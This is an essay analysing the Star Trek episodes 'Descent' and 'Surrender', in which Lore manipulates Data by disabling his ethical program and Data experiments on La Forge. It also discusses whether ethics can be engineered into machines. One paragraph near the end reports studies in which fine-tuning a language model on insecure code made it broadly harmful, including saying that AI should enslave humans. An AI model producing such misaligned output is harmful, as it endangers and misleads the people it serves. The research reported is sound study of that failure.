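"Descent" grew out of a memo that the writer Jeri Taylor sent to Michael Piller in March 1993. She proposed that Data become erratic and that the mysterious leader of powerful new aliens turn out to be Lore. According to Memory Alpha's *Descent (episode)*, Taylor likened the idea to *Heart of Darkness*, Joseph Conrad's novella about a journey upriver to a man who has made himself a tyrant. Ronald D. Moore, who wrote the first script, suggested making the aliens the Borg. The writers also had in mind David Koresh, leader of the Branch Davidian sect, whose standoff with federal agents ended in a deadly fire while the crew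 was filming part one.

### How Lore corrupts Data

The Borg normally share a single mind and absorb other species rather than simply killing them. At an outpost on Ohniaka III, Riker's team meets Borg who use names, mourn one another and kill everyone they find. When one attacks Data, he flies into a rage and kills it with his hands. He calls this his first emotion, although in an earlier episode, "Deja Q", he laughed and said it felt wonderful.

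Data is worried because he enjoyed the killing. Deanna Troi, the ship's counselor, tells him that feelings are neither positive nor negative and that only what people do with them is good or bad. He tries to make himself angry again by fighting simulated Borg, making them stronger each time he fails. He then asks La Forge to help him turn off the simulator's safety limits, but La Forge refuses.

Picard later leaves Data alone to examine a Borg prisoner, Crosis. Crosis activates a device on his own body that visibly affects Data, then asks whether killing felt good. Data answers that Soong gave him a program that defines right and wrong, but admits that killing felt good. Crosis asks whether he would kill La Forge to feel that way again, and Data says he would. Data and Crosis escape in a shuttle. Picard's search party follows them to a distant planet and finds Lore leading the Borg, with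 Data at his side.

Lore blames Picard for the state of his Borg followers. A year earlier, the *Enterprise* crew rescued a young Borg, named him Hugh and sent him home with a sense of himself as an individual. That sense of individuality spread through his ship, and the Borg aboard could no longer function. Lore gave them the purpose of becoming wholly artificial beings like himself and Data.

La Forge works out how Lore controls Data after seeing, through his visor, a carrier wave passing from Lore to Data. According to the official summary reprinted in TrekCore's *Descent, Part II*, he theorizes that Lore is transmitting only the negative part of his emotional program and that someone has dismantled Data's ethical subroutines. DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch traces the emotions to the chip Lore stole in "Brothers".

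Later events support La Forge's view, because Data recovers his conscience when his friends restart his ethical program. But it is unclear when Lore disabled it. Data can still describe his ethics to Crosis minutes before he agrees that he would kill his best friend. Crosis's device may have begun to shut the program down, or Data's craving for emotion may already have been overpowering it.

Lore also makes Data depend on him. Data has always wanted to feel, and Lore is now his only source of feeling. When Data starts to waver, Lore hurts him and reduces the flow of emotion until Data begs for more. TrekCore's summary compares Data to an addict, and DeCandido says Lore handles him the way one deals with a junkie.

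### The experiment on La Forge

Lore wants to replace the Borg's living brains with artificial ones, but his attempts have left his test subjects with severe brain damage. He decides to use the prisoners instead, to spare the Borg further deaths. Data straps La Forge to a table, deadens his pain receptors and puts probes into his head. He plans to kill La Forge's brain cells with radiation and build a positronic net in their place. Memory Alpha's recap gives the procedure a 60 percent mortality rate, while DeCandido's gives La Forge a 60 percent chance of survival.

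Back in the cell, Troi calls a Borg guard over to help Picard, who is pretending to be ill. Picard pulls a cable from the guard's neck and steals a transceiver. La Forge, groggy and without his visor, explains between sessions how to make it emit a kedion pulse, a fictional signal that can restart Data's ethical program. After Data takes La Forge away again, Picard triggers the pulse while La Forge reminds Data of their friendship and of the day Data tried to swim and sank to the bottom of a lake. Data stops just before the irreversible step and makes up a reason for the delay.

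When Data comes for Picard, he insists that the experiments serve the greater good. Picard asks where Data's idea of good comes from, if not from his ethical program, and how wrong actions can lead to a greater good. Picard can make this appeal because Data still talks about good and bad, though he has lost whatever made him act on those ideas.

Lore interrupts and orders Data to kill Picard in front of the assembled Borg. Data refuses because it would be wrong. Lore then announces that he will sacrifice his own brother, but Hugh, who has been hiding in the caves with a group of rebel Borg, attacks Lore first. Riker and Worf open fire from above, and Lore runs.

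Data follows Lore, who asks him to leave with him and then tries to unsettle him with another burst of emotion. Data shoots Lore and prepares to switch him off. Lore warns that Data will never feel emotions again without him, and Data says he knows. Lore's last words are "I love you, brother." In the first draft, Data killed Lore in a long phaser fight, but Piller asked for something less overt.

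The crew takes Lore apart. Data recovers the damaged emotion chip and wants to destroy it, because he values La Forge's friendship more than having feelings. La Forge persuades him to keep it until he is ready.

Nobody involved seems to have been very happy with the second part. Spiner liked the idea that Lore "believed in what he was doing", but thought the story was too big for a seven-day shoot. Taylor said that the writers had too many themes and did justice to none of them. Epsicokhan gave it two stars in *Descent, Part II* (Jammer's Reviews) and compared it to a slowly deflating balloon. DeCandido gave it two out of ten, complaining that Lore had become boring and that his plan made no sense. Lore and Data promise to destroy the Federation at the end of part one, but do nothing about it in part two. It is also unclear whether Lore wants the Borg to be more emotional or more like machines.

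### Can engineers build ethics in?

In *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, Grech, Scerri and Zammit treat "Descent" as a warning to real engineers. They argue that the more independently machines act, the more they will need some ability to judge right from wrong. Once Lore has disabled Data's ethical program, Data no longer cares whether he hurts his friend. They conclude that the "rigid instantiation of ethical subroutines" is essential to avoid building a real Lore, or a real version of the Data he controlled.

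Their other main example comes from *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001), in which the ship's doctor is a hologram. In "Equinox", the crew of another ship deletes the ethical subroutines of its own hologram, which then helps them kill aliens for fuel. Later they do the same to *Voyager*'s doctor, who becomes willing to harm a crewmate to get information from her. Afterwards he finds it disconcerting that anyone can turn him into Mr. Hyde by flicking a switch.

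"Descent" supports the first half of this argument. On Ohniaka III, with his ethical program apparently still running, Data kills an attacker in anger and is troubled by the pleasure he takes in it. He experiments on a helpless friend while the program is off, but once it is back on he refuses to kill Picard, even though Lore can still send him emotions. The program seems to account for the change, although the story never shows Data with the program off and no emotions. Without anger or a craving to satisfy, he might have had no reason to hurt anyone.

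The second half holds up much less well. Soong did build ethics into Data, but as a separate program that an outsider could switch off, whereas Asimov's Three Laws are inseparable from the robot's brain. If Grech and colleagues mean that kind of inseparability by "rigid", Data's ethics were never rigid. They acknowledge that other people might tamper with a machine's values, or that a self-aware machine might thwart them, but they do not explain how a rigid design would prevent this. They also cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who doubt that anyone can reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws. If they are right, an unchangeable program would also preserve its mistakes.

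Lore is an awkward example for them too. They say he had trouble adapting to the ethical subroutines Soong created for him, whereas in "Brothers" Soong blames the emotions. If their version is correct, Soong's attempt to build ethics into Lore failed without any tampering.

A removable program also has an advantage. Picard is no engineer, yet he restored Data's conscience from a prison cell with one stolen part, and so saved La Forge, because there was a distinct program to restart. If Soong had spread Data's ethics throughout his mind, they would have been harder for Lore to remove but also harder for Picard to repair. Data's real weakness is that he can't control who reaches the program. One commenter on DeCandido's rewatch joked that Data has no password controls, and wondered why Lore's signal didn't switch the program off again after the restart. Soong's homing signal had exposed the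 same weakness three years earlier in "Brothers", and nobody seems to have fixed it since.

DeCandido scoffed at the idea that turning off one program could make Data a completely different person. Christopher L. Bennett found the idea plausible. He pointed out that damage to the brain's ventromedial prefrontal cortex can make people's moral judgments less compassionate. He added that Data's ethical program might be large and closely tied to the rest of his behavior.

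Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, offer a real case of a narrow change with broad effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original. Some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the training answers were secure, or when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for purposes such as teaching. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 percent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred benign examples could restore such a model.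 After 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers were still misaligned, and after 120 of correct health advice, 0.5 percent. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to fix. Like Data, the models became harmful far beyond the original change and recovered quickly. The main difference is that the researchers trained the models on bad examples rather than removing an ethics module. Protecting a separate ethical program from people like Lore would not obviously prevent harm that arises this way.

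### Two brothers in one body

Lore did not return to the screen until 2023, in the third season of *Star Trek: Picard*, a sequel series about the retired captain. By then Data had died, and Altan Soong, Noonien's son, had built a new android that contained both brothers' personalities. *Perfect Monsters* (2023), a review of the episode "Dominion", criticizes the series for being inconsistent about which other personalities the android contained. A week earlier, the series had described it as a mixture of Data, Lore, Altan Soong, an earlier android called B-4, and Lal, the daughter Data built in "The Offspring".

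In "Dominion", Lore wrecks the *Titan* crew's plan to trap Vadic, the leader of a band of hostile shape-shifters, and she captures the ship. In the next episode, "Surrender", she kills one of the bridge officers and threatens to kill more. The crew needs someone who can think fast enough to take the ship's systems back from her. Data could do it, but he shares his brain with Lore, and only a partition separates them.

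According to StarTrek.com's *RECAP* of "Surrender", La Forge believes that only the partition stops Lore from erasing Data. Picard asks whether Data could erase Lore instead, and La Forge answers that Data's ethical subroutines do not permit him to take a life of any kind. This is hard to reconcile with "Descent", in which Data, with his ethical program restored, shot Lore and shut him down, with every reason to think the shutdown was permanent. La Forge can be right only if shutting down an android does not count as killing him. With no other options left, La Forge removes the partition.

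The brothers meet inside their shared mind, where Data's memories appear as keepsakes. Lore calls them worthless and says that only power and conquest measure success. He is bitter that Data received all the love and friendship while he was abandoned. Lore snatches the pipe Data used when playing Sherlock Holmes, and Data weakens. Data then stops resisting and hands over the rest, including a hologram of Tasha Yar, the cards from his poker games with the crew and, finally, his cat, Spot. Data explains that he has had everything while Lore has had nothing. He fades away, and on the monitor outside, Lore's red replaces Data's blue.

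Then the red turns violet. Data reappears and tells his brother that he knew Lore would want the memories as trophies. Those memories make Data who he is, so Lore has turned himself into Data by taking them. They embrace and say goodbye, Lore fades, and the android wakes up and retakes the ship.

### Defeated, absorbed or reformed?

Lore thinks he is winning until the last moment, but he is defeated without ever agreeing to a merger. DeCandido (2023) writes in *Consequences that Haven't Happened Yet* that Data only pretended to surrender. A *Star Trek* essay at Women at Warp similarly describes the gift as a tactic by Data, who knows exactly what Lore will do.

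According to the caption to a clip on the official *Star Trek* site, however, Lore became Data and they are now one. Violet is a mixture of the brothers' two colors. When the android wakes, he says that he is still Data but also Lore, B-4 and the other personalities in the body. He can feel emotions, and he uses contractions, the habit that distinguished Lore in "Datalore." DeCandido describes a new being with Data's compassion and Lore's snottiness.

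Lore is best described as absorbed, since some of his manner survives in the new android but none of his aims do. Calling this reform would be generous, because he never regrets anything or decides to live differently. One reader of DeCandido's review was pleased that the writers had not tried to redeem him.

Data's method is also hard to reconcile with the rule La Forge described. He tricks Lore into doing something that ends Lore's separate existence, without attacking him. If that amounts to a death, Data has found a way around his ethical subroutines. If not, part of Lore is still in the android, and Data's friends accept remarkably quickly that he is safe, given Lore's record of impersonating him. The best evidence that Data has won is that the android uses his control of the ship to save the crew and then gives that control back.

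"Surrender" also changes the account of what makes Data good. In "Descent", his goodness depends on a program that Lore can turn off. In "Surrender", it seems to come from a lifetime of friendship, and Data's memories of it are enough to change even Lore when he takes them. This fits Lore's complaint that nobody loved him, and the view that Soong's treatment of him did much of the damage. But it supports that view only weakly, because Lore does not live through these experiences himself. He stops being Lore as he takes on the memories of someone who already knew how to value them.

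### Lore in the comics

Lore also appears in the comic book series *Star Trek: Defiant* and in the comics story *Lore War* (2025), in which he remakes reality with himself as its god. Both are tie-ins to the screen series, so they don't settle what became of him in "Surrender". On screen, he comes closest to godhood in "Descent", where he offers himself to a shipload of lost Borg as something to believe in.
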